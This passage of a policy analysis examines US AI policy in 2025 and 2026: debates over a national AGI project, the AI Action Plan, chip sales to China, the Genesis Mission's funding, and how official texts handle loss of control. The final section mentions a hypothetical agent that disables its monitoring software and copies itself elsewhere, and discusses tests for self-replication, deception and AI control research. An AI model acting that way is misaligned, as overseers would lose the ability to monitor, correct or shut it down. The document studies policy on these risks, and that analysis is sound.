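Sacks gave his reasons in a post on X on 9 August 2025, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduced in full. He argued that, contrary to prediction, no model had rapidly improved itself and left the rest behind. The leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another. Five American companies were competing at the frontier, which he thought pushed each to do its best and helped the country win. He called AGI overhyped and wrote that "Oppenheimer has left the building", referring to the physicist who ran Los Alamos.

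Sacks also objected on political grounds. He thought the most likely dystopia was "a marriage of corporate and state power" that used AI for censorship and control. Several strong companies would make that harder. Merging the laboratories under government command, as Aschenbrenner proposed, would create the concentration of power that Sacks feared.

His technical argument is the weaker of the two. Close competition in August 2025 showed only that no company had yet achieved runaway self-improvement, and Sacks conceded that the situation could change. Since then, AI systems have taken on a growing share of AI research. His political objection doesn't depend on AGI being far away. If anything, it becomes stronger as AI systems become more powerful, because whoever controlled a single national project would have more power.

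Kratsios put more weight on markets. He wanted the government to fund research, remove regulation and help companies sell abroad. He preferred to leave AI rules to the regulators who already know each field, with the Food and Drug Administration handling AI in medical diagnosis and the Transportation Department handling AI in cars. This arrangement leaves no central AI authority that could easily start managing a national project.

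Ball expected much more from the technology than Sacks did, but he too opposed putting the government in charge. He summarised the plan's premise as "This is happening, and the government's not leading it". He thought officials should work with that development and use it to strengthen American power. In the June 2026 interview he warned that a government monopoly on frontier AI could be dangerous for civil liberties under any president. He compared society to a computer in which millions of people work on a problem at once. He argued that if a small group of officials makes the decisions in secret, most of that capacity is wasted and their mistakes are harder to catch.

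Ball gave this interview as he was about to join OpenAI, which a state takeover would absorb or put out of business, but his opposition to a government project predated the job. His position would also hold up better than Sacks's after a breakthrough. Clear evidence that AGI was close would undermine Sacks's claim that it is overhyped, but it would make Ball's case against a monopoly more urgent.

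### The case that the plan serves a race to AGI anyway

A government can help companies reach AGI without adopting that goal. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the US government under both Biden and Trump has acted as "chief enabler" of American AI firms, through investment, executive authority and a reluctance to regulate. Some of those firms, including OpenAI, openly aim for AGI.

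Much of the Action Plan fits this description, since it calls for things an AGI project would need. The infrastructure pillar is meant to supply data centres and electricity, the inputs that Aschenbrenner expected to become scarce. Officials would also help AI developers protect their innovations against hackers and disloyal employees, and the intelligence agencies would gather information on foreign frontier projects.

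The plan also recommends that the Defense Department make agreements with cloud companies giving it priority access to computing power in a national emergency. Ball said in 2026 that this passage "obliquely references" the idea of the military commandeering the country's data centres and joining them together. He compared it to Aschenbrenner's ideas and said the wording was dull enough for most readers to miss it.

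The wording is also narrower than his interpretation. It concerns negotiated agreements that would let the department use AI fully during a significant conflict. In a war over Taiwan, for example, the military might need far more capacity to analyse satellite images, and would then take over chips that had been used to answer customers' questions. That is very different from training a new model, although nothing in the recommendation would prevent the department from doing so.

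The section on high-security data centres has similar limits. The AI Action Plan calls for these sites to withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which sounds like Aschenbrenner's demand for protection against Chinese spies. But Ball told Statecraft that the standards would cover only data centres under contract to the military and intelligence agencies. The private sites where companies train their best models would get advice and cooperation but no new security requirements.

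The plan probably brings AGI closer, since cheaper power and faster construction help anyone who trains large models. But a company needs the same chips and electricity to serve a billion users as to train the next model, so the infrastructure pillar would look much the same if officials cared only about adoption. The plan differs from a race to AGI in that it doesn't require anyone in government to ask whether the companies are getting closer to AGI.

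### Chips for China

Decisions on selling advanced AI chips to China are a good test of what officials mean by winning, because the three meanings give different advice:

| Meaning of winning | Advice on selling chips to China |
|---|---|
| Build AGI first | Refuse, because computing power is the main input China lacks |
| Have the largest ecosystem | Sell, so that Chinese developers keep building on American hardware |
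| Adopt AI fastest | Refuse for as long as American buyers are short of chips |

The plan itself leans towards denying adversaries access to advanced computing, which it calls a matter of national security. It proposes new controls on components of chip-making machines and suggests exploring ways to verify where a chip is. But Ball pointed out that the plan leaves open which chips the government should control. It asks only that officials enforce whatever rules are in place.

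The administration was already loosening those rules. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with earlier controls, but it reversed that decision in July. Kratsios said that each sale would need a licence, and that the highest-end chips must stay out of China to protect America's lead. He said his main worry about Chinese companies using foreign data centres was large training runs, and that he worried much less about someone running a small Chinese app.

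In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, with the government taking 25% of the proceeds. The Commerce Department issued a rule in January 2026 allowing case-by-case approval if, among other conditions, American buyers had enough supply.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made the ecosystem argument for such sales, which is that if Chinese companies can't buy American chips, China will develop its own industry and eventually flood the world market, as it has with other products. Ball considered this a reasonable strategy but thought the administration needed to specify how much better than China's best chip an American export may be, and how many units companies may sell. If the margin were 20% and the limit 300,000 chips a year, for instance, manufacturers and their customers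 could plan around those figures. The limit matters because the Taiwanese company TSMC can make only so many advanced chips, and those that go to China aren't available to American buyers.

The sales are hard to reconcile with a race to AGI. Someone who believed, as Aschenbrenner does, that a lead of a few months could decide the balance of power wouldn't sell a rival one of the best chips on the market for a 25% share. The ecosystem meaning explains the decisions better, but not completely. If officials had cared only about market share, they would have allowed exports of Nvidia's best chips too. They seem to have wanted Chinese developers to depend on American hardware without catching up, and the government also stood to make money.

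By June 2026 Beijing was restricting purchases of American chips to build up its own chip industry. Ball believed that some chips were still being sold and that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were begging their government for more. He thought the restriction might prove a serious mistake for China. Beijing's policy supports Huang's premise that dependence on American chips is a strategic weakness, since the Chinese government is willing to hold back its own AI companies to avoid it. But that willingness also means the United States may not be able to create the dependence by offering to sell chips.

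### What agencies had carried out

On 14 January 2026 a House subcommittee held a hearing on the plan, with Kratsios as the only witness. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the House Science Committee's background paper for the hearing, lists what agencies had done so far. The National Science Foundation had offered up to $100 million for a network of laboratories that scientists can operate remotely with AI. It was also putting $75 million into open AI models for science, and Nvidia was adding $77 million. It had also announced a centre to run the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power.

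The plan also endorsed several efforts that had begun before its release. Trump signed an executive order on AI education in April 2025, and the National Science Foundation asked for comments on a new research strategy the same month. The Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute in June.

The science foundation's two commitments total at most $175 million, about 0.14% of the $122 billion a year needed to match the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy today. They fund scientific tools and leave the development of frontier models to companies.

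In June 2026, Ball gave a broader estimate that agencies had completed 30% to 40% of the plan's actions in 11 months. That would be roughly 30 to 35 of the 90 or so actions. He was impressed by how quickly the military had adopted AI, and he expected the federal energy regulator to announce faster grid connections for large electricity users within days. As the plan's drafter, he had an interest in a favorable estimate. Outsiders also can't fully check his estimate, because some of the work on military adoption and national security is classified.

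Agencies moved from discussing the use of federal land to arranging contracts for it. The Energy Department invited proposals for data centres at its Idaho laboratory in September 2025, and the lease in Pike County, Ohio, followed in March 2026. Ball had wanted less emphasis on federal land than Biden had given it, because he thought that a lack of land wasn't holding back construction and that the government would be a difficult landlord.

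Exports went less smoothly. In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice, cutting off everyone who wasn't a "US person", and Anthropic's Fable model went off the market. Ball had spent months assuring foreign governments that the United States wouldn't switch off their AI in a dispute. He thought the decision confirmed those governments' worst fears and went against the spirit of the plan. It reflected badly on a strategy that depends on other countries trusting American technology. Ball said career staff and junior appointees were mostly carrying out the plan well, but senior officials reacted to events without consulting it.

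### The four features

The Action Plan is not a national AGI project. Its stated aim is dominance, which officials could claim to have achieved without AGI. It adds no public money, and the grants that followed came from existing budgets.

The AI Action Plan includes almost no state direction of AI development. It says the choice between releasing an open or a closed model is "fundamentally up to the developer", and it leaves the choice of what to train to developers as well. The government does have some influence, though more over how companies sell AI than how they build it. A company that wants federal contracts has to meet the neutrality standards, and the government will choose which groups of companies get help with exports.

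Government priority over other buyers of computing power is only a proposal, and it would apply only in emergencies. Even without agreements with cloud companies, the government could try to seize computing power under the Defense Production Act, as Ball acknowledged. He doubts that it will, because it depends on the AI laboratories for military capability, and because banks, universities and other businesses would object to losing the AI they use. Those objections depend on AI being widely used, so the plan may make a later takeover harder by promoting adoption.

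## The Genesis Mission and its Manhattan Project comparison

The Action Plan didn't mention the Manhattan Project, but Chris Wright, the energy secretary, had been comparing AI to it since February 2025, his first month in office. That month he spoke to reporters outside Robert Oppenheimer's old house in Los Alamos. Laskey's *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’* reported his view that the United States had to come out ahead in AI. On 28 February he visited Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the wartime project enriched uranium, and said, "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2." In July he called the AI race "the second Manhattan project" in a post on X, according to The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary*.

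Wright's announcements at Oak Ridge were more modest than the Manhattan Project comparison. WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2* reports that his department would promote nuclear energy there, mainly to power AI. Wright and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also helped open a joint session for more than 1,000 department scientists and OpenAI employees, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025). In this effort, the government seems to have contributed electricity and scientific help while companies built the models.

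The comparison is also natural for an energy secretary, because the Department of Energy and its national laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project. A secretary visiting Los Alamos or Oak Ridge would probably mention the project regardless of the announcement.

On 24 November 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14363, launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. In it he called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Wright had earlier used the comparison for the contest to lead in AI, whereas Trump applied it to the use of AI in science. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the goal as doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

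### What the order set up

Trump's order opens by describing a race for "global technology dominance" in AI, much as the Action Plan does. But according to the Federal Register text, the mission's purpose is to "accelerate the application of AI for transformative scientific discovery". The order doesn't mention AGI. It promises faster "AI development" as well as wider use, but it calls for "domain-specific foundation models", which are large models trained on data from one field, such as protein structures or alloys.

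The main thing the department must build is the American Science and Security Platform. This shared system gives researchers access to the department's supercomputers and secure cloud computing, federal scientific datasets, specialised models, simulation software and AI agents that can plan and run parts of a study. It is also meant to connect researchers to laboratories where robots carry out experiments.

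The energy secretary is responsible for the platform. Wright gave the daily work to Darío Gil, his under secretary for science, who had spent decades at IBM and led its research. Kratsios coordinates the other agencies from the White House science office. Neither Gil nor Kratsios gains any authority over AI companies. The order's deadlines, converted from days into dates, are:

| Due | Task |
|---|---|
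| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific challenges |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing resources available |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
| 22 July 2026 | Review the laboratories' ability to run AI-directed experiments |
| 21 August 2026 | Try to show the platform working on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026 | Send the president a first annual report |

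The department announced 26 challenges in February. Officials showed the platform at a Washington summit on 22 July, a month before the August deadline. The demonstration was a recorded video, shown after several delays, and FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported that some of the audience were slightly disappointed.

Companies take part by agreement, and none has to join, hand over a model or change what it trains. Trump told the secretary to write standard terms for joint research, data use and model sharing. The secretary must also set policies on who owns, licenses and sells inventions from the mission, including those from experiments an AI system directed. If a chemical company's agent found a new catalyst in federal data, for example, these policies would determine whether the company could patent it. Outside users must pass vetting and follow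 the department's security rules.

The order provides no money (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*) and repeatedly makes the work depend on available appropriations.

### How a team might use the platform

One project the department chose in October 2026 shows what the platform is for. A team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign wants to extract rare-earth elements, which manufacturers need for strong magnets, more efficiently. The chemists are designing molecules that attach to a metal when they gain or lose an electron, so that a small voltage can make them capture and then release the metal. Separating neighbouring rare earths is difficult because they behave almost identically, so most molecules that attach to one also attach to the next.

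With invented numbers, the work could go like this:

1. A chemist signs in with a university account and picks a company's general-purpose model from a menu. There is no separate contract to negotiate.
2. An agent running on that model searches the national laboratories' data and proposes 50,000 candidate molecules.
3. A specialised chemistry model estimates how tightly each would hold neodymium and its neighbours, and keeps the best 500.
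4. A supercomputer simulates those 500 in detail and keeps 20.
5. A laboratory makes the 20, measures them and feeds the results back to the chemistry model, whose next estimates should be better.

The last step is valuable because chemists rarely publish their failures, so a model trained on journal articles gets few examples of molecules that didn't work. Scientists could already do each step separately, but the platform should save them much of the time they now spend on contracts, file formats and queues.

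Much of this is still being built. The National Science Foundation committed $380 million in July to set up 20 automated laboratories, and Gil has said that preparing old datasets for AI will take a huge effort. The general-purpose model in the first step comes from a company, and the department arranges access to it but doesn't train it.

### The first year

The Genesis Mission had 297 projects at 369 institutions by its first anniversary, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). The department invited proposals in March 2026, offering $293 million, and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. It picked 278 in July. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to build nuclear facilities faster and more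 cheaply.

In October the Department of Energy added 12 larger awards worth $159 million. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) lists them and describes the work as "Super Intelligence" for science, using the new official term for AI. One award goes to Commonwealth Fusion Systems for a digital twin of its SPARC fusion device, a simulation detailed enough for engineers to test operating plans before using them on the machine. In another Genesis Mission project, Brookhaven National Laboratory is leading work on an electricity grid model that should simulate up to a billion scenarios in 24 hours.

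The department also brought a new supercomputer, Lux, into operation at Oak Ridge in less than a year. These are mostly measures of effort, though. At the anniversary, the first teams had held their awards for only four months, too short to judge them by their discoveries. The goal of doubling scientific productivity will be hard to check even after ten years because there is no agreed way to measure it.

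Other agencies joined in July, when Kratsios announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) counts more than 15 agencies, while the Energy Department counts 20. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that the Pentagon expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and over $1.3 billion in 2027. The Pentagon's part of the mission includes using AI agents to speed up the design and testing of conventional and nuclear weapon components.

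Such a commitment is an agency's plan to spend, and most of the Pentagon's share was for a year that Congress hadn't yet funded. UIDP, a network of universities and companies, noted that the source of the $5 billion was unclear, because Congress had appropriated only about $300 million for the mission.

Industry's contribution grew from just over $800 million in July to $2.5 billion in November, while the consortium grew from about 40 partner organisations to about 70. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, describes the $2.5 billion as computing, access to models, and tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. Companies set these prices themselves, so a contribution valued at $100 million may cost the giver much less. IBM's share, for example, is up to $50 million of access to its quantum computers over five years.

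### The argument over money

In December 2025, the Department of Energy awarded the first large sum, $320 million, mainly to its own laboratories. According to IFP, a think tank, most of the mission's early money came from the department's ordinary budget, including money for work that its Office of Science already funded. The 2025 tax law added $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the agency that looks after nuclear weapons. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, concluded that the department was labelling all its money as Genesis funding rather than committing anything new.

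The administration requested $1.2 billion for fiscal year 2027 for a new AI and quantum office in the department. Both chambers rejected the request. The Senate committee's draft allows up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work, split among three of the department's offices. House appropriators said they supported the mission but wanted more detail on its costs and infrastructure, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). Congress seems willing to fund the research, but with less than half the money requested and without the new office.

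Scientists outside the mission worry that it is taking money from their research. The Office of Science has a budget of about $8.2 billion and is the country's largest funder of physical science. When the department reorganised in November 2025, observers told the science journalist Adrian Cho that the office could shrink and be left with research nobody else wanted. A year later, in an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil rejected reports that he was diverting research funds to Genesis.

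There is little public evidence on whether the Genesis Mission has drawn money from traditional grants. Granted AI's *DOE’s AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants*, a post on a grant-services company's blog, reports that nuclear physics grants fell 18%, to $196 million. Even if that figure is right, a fall in one field doesn't show where the money went.

The American Institute of Physics reported that House appropriators proposed a 1% rise for the Office of Science, where Trump had asked for a 15% cut. That rise is about $82 million, and the Senate's limit for Genesis is almost six times as much. Some of the Genesis money would come from the other two offices, but other science would still have to shrink unless much of the work is research the department was already funding under another name. So Gil's denial is easiest to believe if Lockwood is right about the relabelling,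 and in that case the national effort is smaller than it looks. The Senate's limit would at least restrict how much the department could move to Genesis.

Congress still hadn't settled the matter on 8 December 2026. The department was running at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire at midnight on 11 December. Rosenberg (2026) reported in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* that the Senate wanted one huge year-end package, while House leaders preferred a separate funding bill. The next day the House Appropriations Committee published its version, which has full-year money only for Congress itself, military construction and veterans (*Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*, 2026). The House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend the stopgap for everything else, including energy,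 to 19 March 2027. If it passes, Genesis will begin its second year with roughly the same budget as in its first.

### Small beside the bomb and beside private spending

The table compares the mission's sums with $122 billion, the cost today of one year's spending at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP (0.4%). It also compares them with private capital spending on AI, rounded to $1 trillion a year, most of which pays for data centres and their chips.

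| Sum | Share of one peak Manhattan Project year | Time private AI investors take to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| Senate draft for Genesis, $467.8 million | 0.4% | 4 hours |
| Rejected request, $1.2 billion | 1.0% | 11 hours |
| Industry contributions, $2.5 billion | 2.0% | 22 hours |
| Federal commitments, $5 billion | 4.1% | 44 hours |

The table makes the mission look larger than it is, because the last two sums cover several years. The $5 billion is about 0.016% of GDP.

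Trump compared the mission with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, not size. Much of what the mission uses was already in place, including 17 national laboratories and about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff. But even the Office of Science's entire yearly budget would be only 7% of $122 billion. Gil told Wilkinson that funding limits the mission's impact.

The comparison is also weak on urgency. The Army took over the bomb project in 1942 and had a weapon three years later, while Gil calls Genesis "a decade-long endeavor". Someone who agreed with Aschenbrenner that AGI could arrive by 2027 would be unlikely to choose a ten-year target for research productivity.

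### The four features

Genesis comes closer to a national project than Stargate or the Action Plan did, but its stated aim is faster science rather than AGI. It could succeed with the models that companies already sell.

The Genesis Mission has public money, although not much of it is clearly new. Officials choose the challenges and the teams, so the state directs what scientists study with AI. It doesn't direct the companies that build the most capable models, which work with the Department of Energy as suppliers and partners. The chosen teams get computing time and models without the usual wait for procurement, but the order includes no DX rating, and private data centres don't have to give up any chips for the mission.

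The result is very like the hypothetical battery programme in the first section.

### A borrowed name or the groundwork for AGI

The best evidence that the name was borrowed is that the department was planning much of this research before Trump took office. A presentation from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) traces the challenges to an exercise in late 2024, when parts of the department proposed 134 AI projects. Reviewers chose 33 and merged the overlapping ones into 26, the same number that the department announced in February 2026. The programme therefore began with scientists asking what AI could do for their fields. The White House later invoked the race with China and the Manhattan Project to explain why the programme mattered.

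Gil's views on openness point the same way. The day after the launch, he and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler argued in the journal Science that researchers who use AI should open their data, methods and code to public scrutiny. General Groves would have had them arrested. (The weapons work will presumably stay secret.)

Someone who sees Genesis as groundwork for an AGI project could accept all this and still argue that it may be useful for purposes its founders didn't intend. An AGI project would need computing power, data, vetted staff and working relations with AI companies, and the mission supplies some of each.

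Computing is the least convincing of these. A Department of Energy timeline (2026) shows that the department is acquiring machines through partnerships with AMD, Oracle and Nvidia. But Epoch AI projects a cost of roughly $27 billion per gigawatt for one Stargate site. At that rate, the $5 billion and the $2.5 billion together would build less than 0.3 of the 7.4 gigawatts that Berg and Ho's AGI project needed. To train the world's largest model, the government would still have to take over private data centres or pay for new ones.

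The data would help more with specialised models than with AGI. Decades of measurements from particle accelerators and nuclear tests can teach a model a great deal about physics, and records of how scientists use agents could help automate research more generally. But the leading companies have built very capable models without most of this material, so the lack of it probably isn't preventing them from building AGI.

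The relationships formed through the Genesis Mission matter more. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, and it must now develop standard terms for sharing models, vetting users and dividing up inventions. Its weapons laboratories will gain experience of running AI agents in secure facilities. If a president decided in 2028 to start an AGI project, officials would know which people to contact, and some of the scientists would already have clearances and accounts. That could save months, which is a lot if Aschenbrenner is right about the value of a short lead.

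In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil also argued that the government's posture towards AI should be "much more proactive", with a larger federal role in shaping new technologies before a crisis or a competitor forces it to act. He was arguing for a stronger state, though not specifically for one that builds AGI.

On the present evidence, Genesis is a science programme, and the Manhattan Project comparison reflects the department's history more than its plans. Genesis does lay groundwork for a national AGI project, but mostly in the form of contracts and experience. The current agreements let officials use companies' models without controlling them. This assessment would change if the department started training a general-purpose model on its own machines or demanded the weights of a company's best model as a condition of partnership.

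## What the documents of 2024 and 2025 say about losing control of AI

The Genesis Mission's agreements let officials use companies' models without controlling the companies. Whether anyone can reliably control the models themselves is a separate problem, and officials wrote much less about it. A government can deal with loss of control at four levels:

1. Naming: an official text acknowledges that an AI system might escape correction by the people responsible for it.
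2. Research: agencies pay for work on preventing this.
3. Testing: someone examines particular systems for signs of it.
4. Conditions: companies may not train or release a system without safeguards against it.

The cost-cutting agent from the first section, which switches off its monitoring software and copies itself to another machine, illustrates how the levels differ. At the first level, a report mentions that agents might do this. At the second, an agency funds a method for finding the hidden copies. At the third, testers put a new model in a simulated company, tell it that the engineers will shut it down that night, and see whether it starts copying itself. At the fourth, a model that does so can't be sold.

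A government can skip levels, for instance by funding useful research without naming the danger. But a clause counts here only if it concerns a system acting against its own operators. Even a strict test of whether a model will help a terrorist make a virus doesn't count, because it concerns misuse.

### The Biden baseline

A year before the commission called for a race to AGI, President Biden included loss of control in an official definition. Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a category of large general-purpose models that are good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Two of its three examples of such tasks are forms of misuse, namely helping amateurs make weapons of mass destruction and automating cyberattacks. The third is "the evasion of human control or oversight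 through means of deception or obfuscation". A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

Companies developing these models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for harmful behaviour. Among other things, the reports had to cover "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". Until the department set its own thresholds, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Biden imposed the requirement under the Defense Production Act, which the commission later wanted to use to prioritize AI orders over others.

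Until the government's standards agency had written guidance on testing, the order required companies to report the results of any tests they had conducted on these subjects, so a company that hadn't tested for self-replication had nothing to report. The order also gave officials no power to stop a release, so a company whose model had copied itself in a test could report the result and release the model the next day.

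In October 2024 the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* assigned the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, to lead voluntary tests of frontier models before release. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", roughly how much a model can do without people. The institute had to test at least two models within 180 days, if companies cooperated. Its aims included finding out whether the models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether they could automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities, which is close to what Aschenbrenner most feared.

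FedScoop noted that the institute already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their models. Before the end of the year, the institute and its British counterpart published test results for one model from each company.

The memorandum also directed eight agencies and departments to prioritise research on AI safety, possibly including interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. It provided no money for this research. The institute could not block a model's release. If testers found that a model could seriously harm public safety, they would tell the developer and recommend a remedy. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) welcomed the memorandum as progress but called for compulsory requirements.

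Biden's officials were worried about rivals as well as about losing control of AI. They warned in the same memorandum that the United States could lose ground to strategic competitors if the government was slow to use AI for national security.

Trump rescinded the order on his first day in office. Three days later, he ordered a review of Biden's AI policy. The review also covered the memorandum, because Biden had issued it to carry out one of the instructions in the rescinded order.

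### The commission and Kuiken's answer

The commission published its recommendations 26 days after the memorandum. They contain nothing on AI safety, alignment or the evaluation of AI models, and the proposed AGI programme includes no tests, safety research or point at which it must stop. The commissioners did ask for an investigation into whether safety certificates for consumer products and medical devices from China were reliable.

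A recommendation is short, and Congress could have added safeguards when drafting a law, so the omission alone doesn't show what the commissioners believed. In the February 2025 interview, Axios asked Michael Kuiken how he had factored in some people's concern that AGI could be dangerous because humans might lose control of it, and whether he thought the concern was real.

Kuiken replied that he "would rather have the United States government with this capability" and that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government any day. He added that there were "definitely risks along the way" and that "we're gonna have to confront those issues and have those conversations".

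The first part of his answer is about which government should have AGI, which matters a great deal for misuse. But if a system escapes its operators' control, the American government no longer has a usable capability, and the operators' commitment to democracy makes little difference. The second part acknowledges risks, but Kuiken left them for later conversations. It would be awkward to raise them then, because a programme that Congress had set up to race would already have contracts, deadlines and a rival to beat. Axios condensed the interview, so he may have said more.

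When asked about regulation in the same interview, Randall Schriver said he didn't think the administration was completely opposed to it. He said the lack of regulation didn't concern him at that point, and that he would worry more if the United States were complacent while China surged ahead.

### Stargate and the Paris speech

The Stargate announcement of January 2025 reached none of the four levels. The speakers didn't mention any danger from AI itself, and the federal help with power and permits came with no conditions on what OpenAI could train. The omission is less surprising than the commission's, since companies rarely discuss their products' dangers in an investment announcement. Sam Altman knew of the concern, because in 2023 he had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

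Vice President JD Vance did talk about safety three weeks later, at an international AI summit in Paris. The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit. Vance (2025), in *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead. The Washington Times (2025) quoted his best-known line: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety."

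People who quote that line often leave out a later one. Vance also told the summit that he didn't mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", according to *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a favourable opinion piece. So the speech doesn't reject safety altogether, but the dangers he described in it all come from people: censorship, ideological bias, and authoritarian governments that steal AI or use it for surveillance and propaganda.

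Vance ended with a story about holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He compared AI to such weapons, which are dangerous in the wrong hands and serve liberty in the right ones. The comparison fits misuse well but leaves out loss of control, because a sword can't act against the intentions of the person holding it.

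Vance argued against safety rules on the grounds that large companies often ask for them because smaller competitors can't afford to comply. That is a good reason to look closely at who drafted a rule, and it would also be a reason to limit a rule to the few companies that train the largest models, as Biden's reporting threshold did. But the argument doesn't bear on whether the danger is real, since a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs.

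### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The full title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new body "Pro-Innovation" and "Pro-Science". Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and CIO Dive quoted his promise that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute's tests had been voluntary, so it is unclear which standards had limited innovators.

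According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This list repeats the first three items in Biden's memorandum, in the same order, but leaves out the fourth, system autonomy. Lutnick added foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

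The words "such as" leave CAISI free to test for autonomy anyway, though the word "demonstrable" could rule it out, depending on who interprets it. Nobody can demonstrate a catastrophic loss of control in advance, but testers can demonstrate some of the behaviour that would lead to one, such as a model copying itself or lying about what it has done.

Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), MacKenzie saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name and pointed out that it would still be the industry's main contact for testing. In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a shift away from reducing long-term risks and towards speed and competition. MacKenzie was right that the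 institution continued, since Lutnick could have closed it and didn't, but Carvao was more accurate about its tasks, at least on loss of control.

### What "control" and "robustness" mean in the Action Plan

Seven weeks later, the White House gave CAISI a good deal of work in the AI Action Plan. The plan's introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with comments from the think tank's experts, includes a promise to stop malicious actors from misusing or stealing American technology and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". The promise doesn't mention loss of control, though "unforeseen risks" could cover it.

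The most relevant passage in the U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) is an objective on "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". The drafters write that the inner workings of frontier AI systems are "poorly understood". Technologists often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict, and that in turn makes it difficult to use where lives are at stake. Three actions follow:

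- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military research, would lead a programme on interpretability, "AI control systems" and "adversarial robustness", together with CAISI and the National Science Foundation.
- The next national strategy for AI research would give priority to the same subjects.
- Several agencies would hold a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities".

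These terms can refer to quite different problems. Interpretability, for example, is useful for both reliability and loss of control. An engineer could use the same tools to find out why a model mistakes a school bus for a tank, or whether a model that appears obedient is hiding its intentions.

"Control" is the hardest term to interpret. AI safety researchers use "AI control" for methods that limit the damage a model can do even if it deliberately works against the people in charge, for example by having a weaker but trusted model check its code. The term probably refers at least partly to that research, since Dean Ball, the main drafter, knew the field and the word appears next to "interpretability". But the plan's stated reason is that the armed forces need predictable systems, so the passage permits research on loss of control without requiring it. A DARPA manager could meet the recommendation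 in full with software that keeps a drone inside its assigned area.

"Use control" has a narrower meaning in the nuclear weapons field, where it refers to the locks and codes that prevent unauthorised people from setting off a weapon. The Energy Department, which looks after those weapons, is one of the hackathon's organisers. If the drafters borrowed the term from there, the testers would look for ways an unauthorised person could operate an AI system, which is a misuse problem.

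"Adversarial robustness" also concerns people, since it means resistance to attackers who feed a model misleading inputs, such as a sticker that makes a camera misread a road sign. The plan uses "robust" in the same sense in its passages on critical infrastructure, which also warn about data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. This kind of robustness makes it harder for outsiders to make a system act against its operators, but it does not address a system that does so without outside help.

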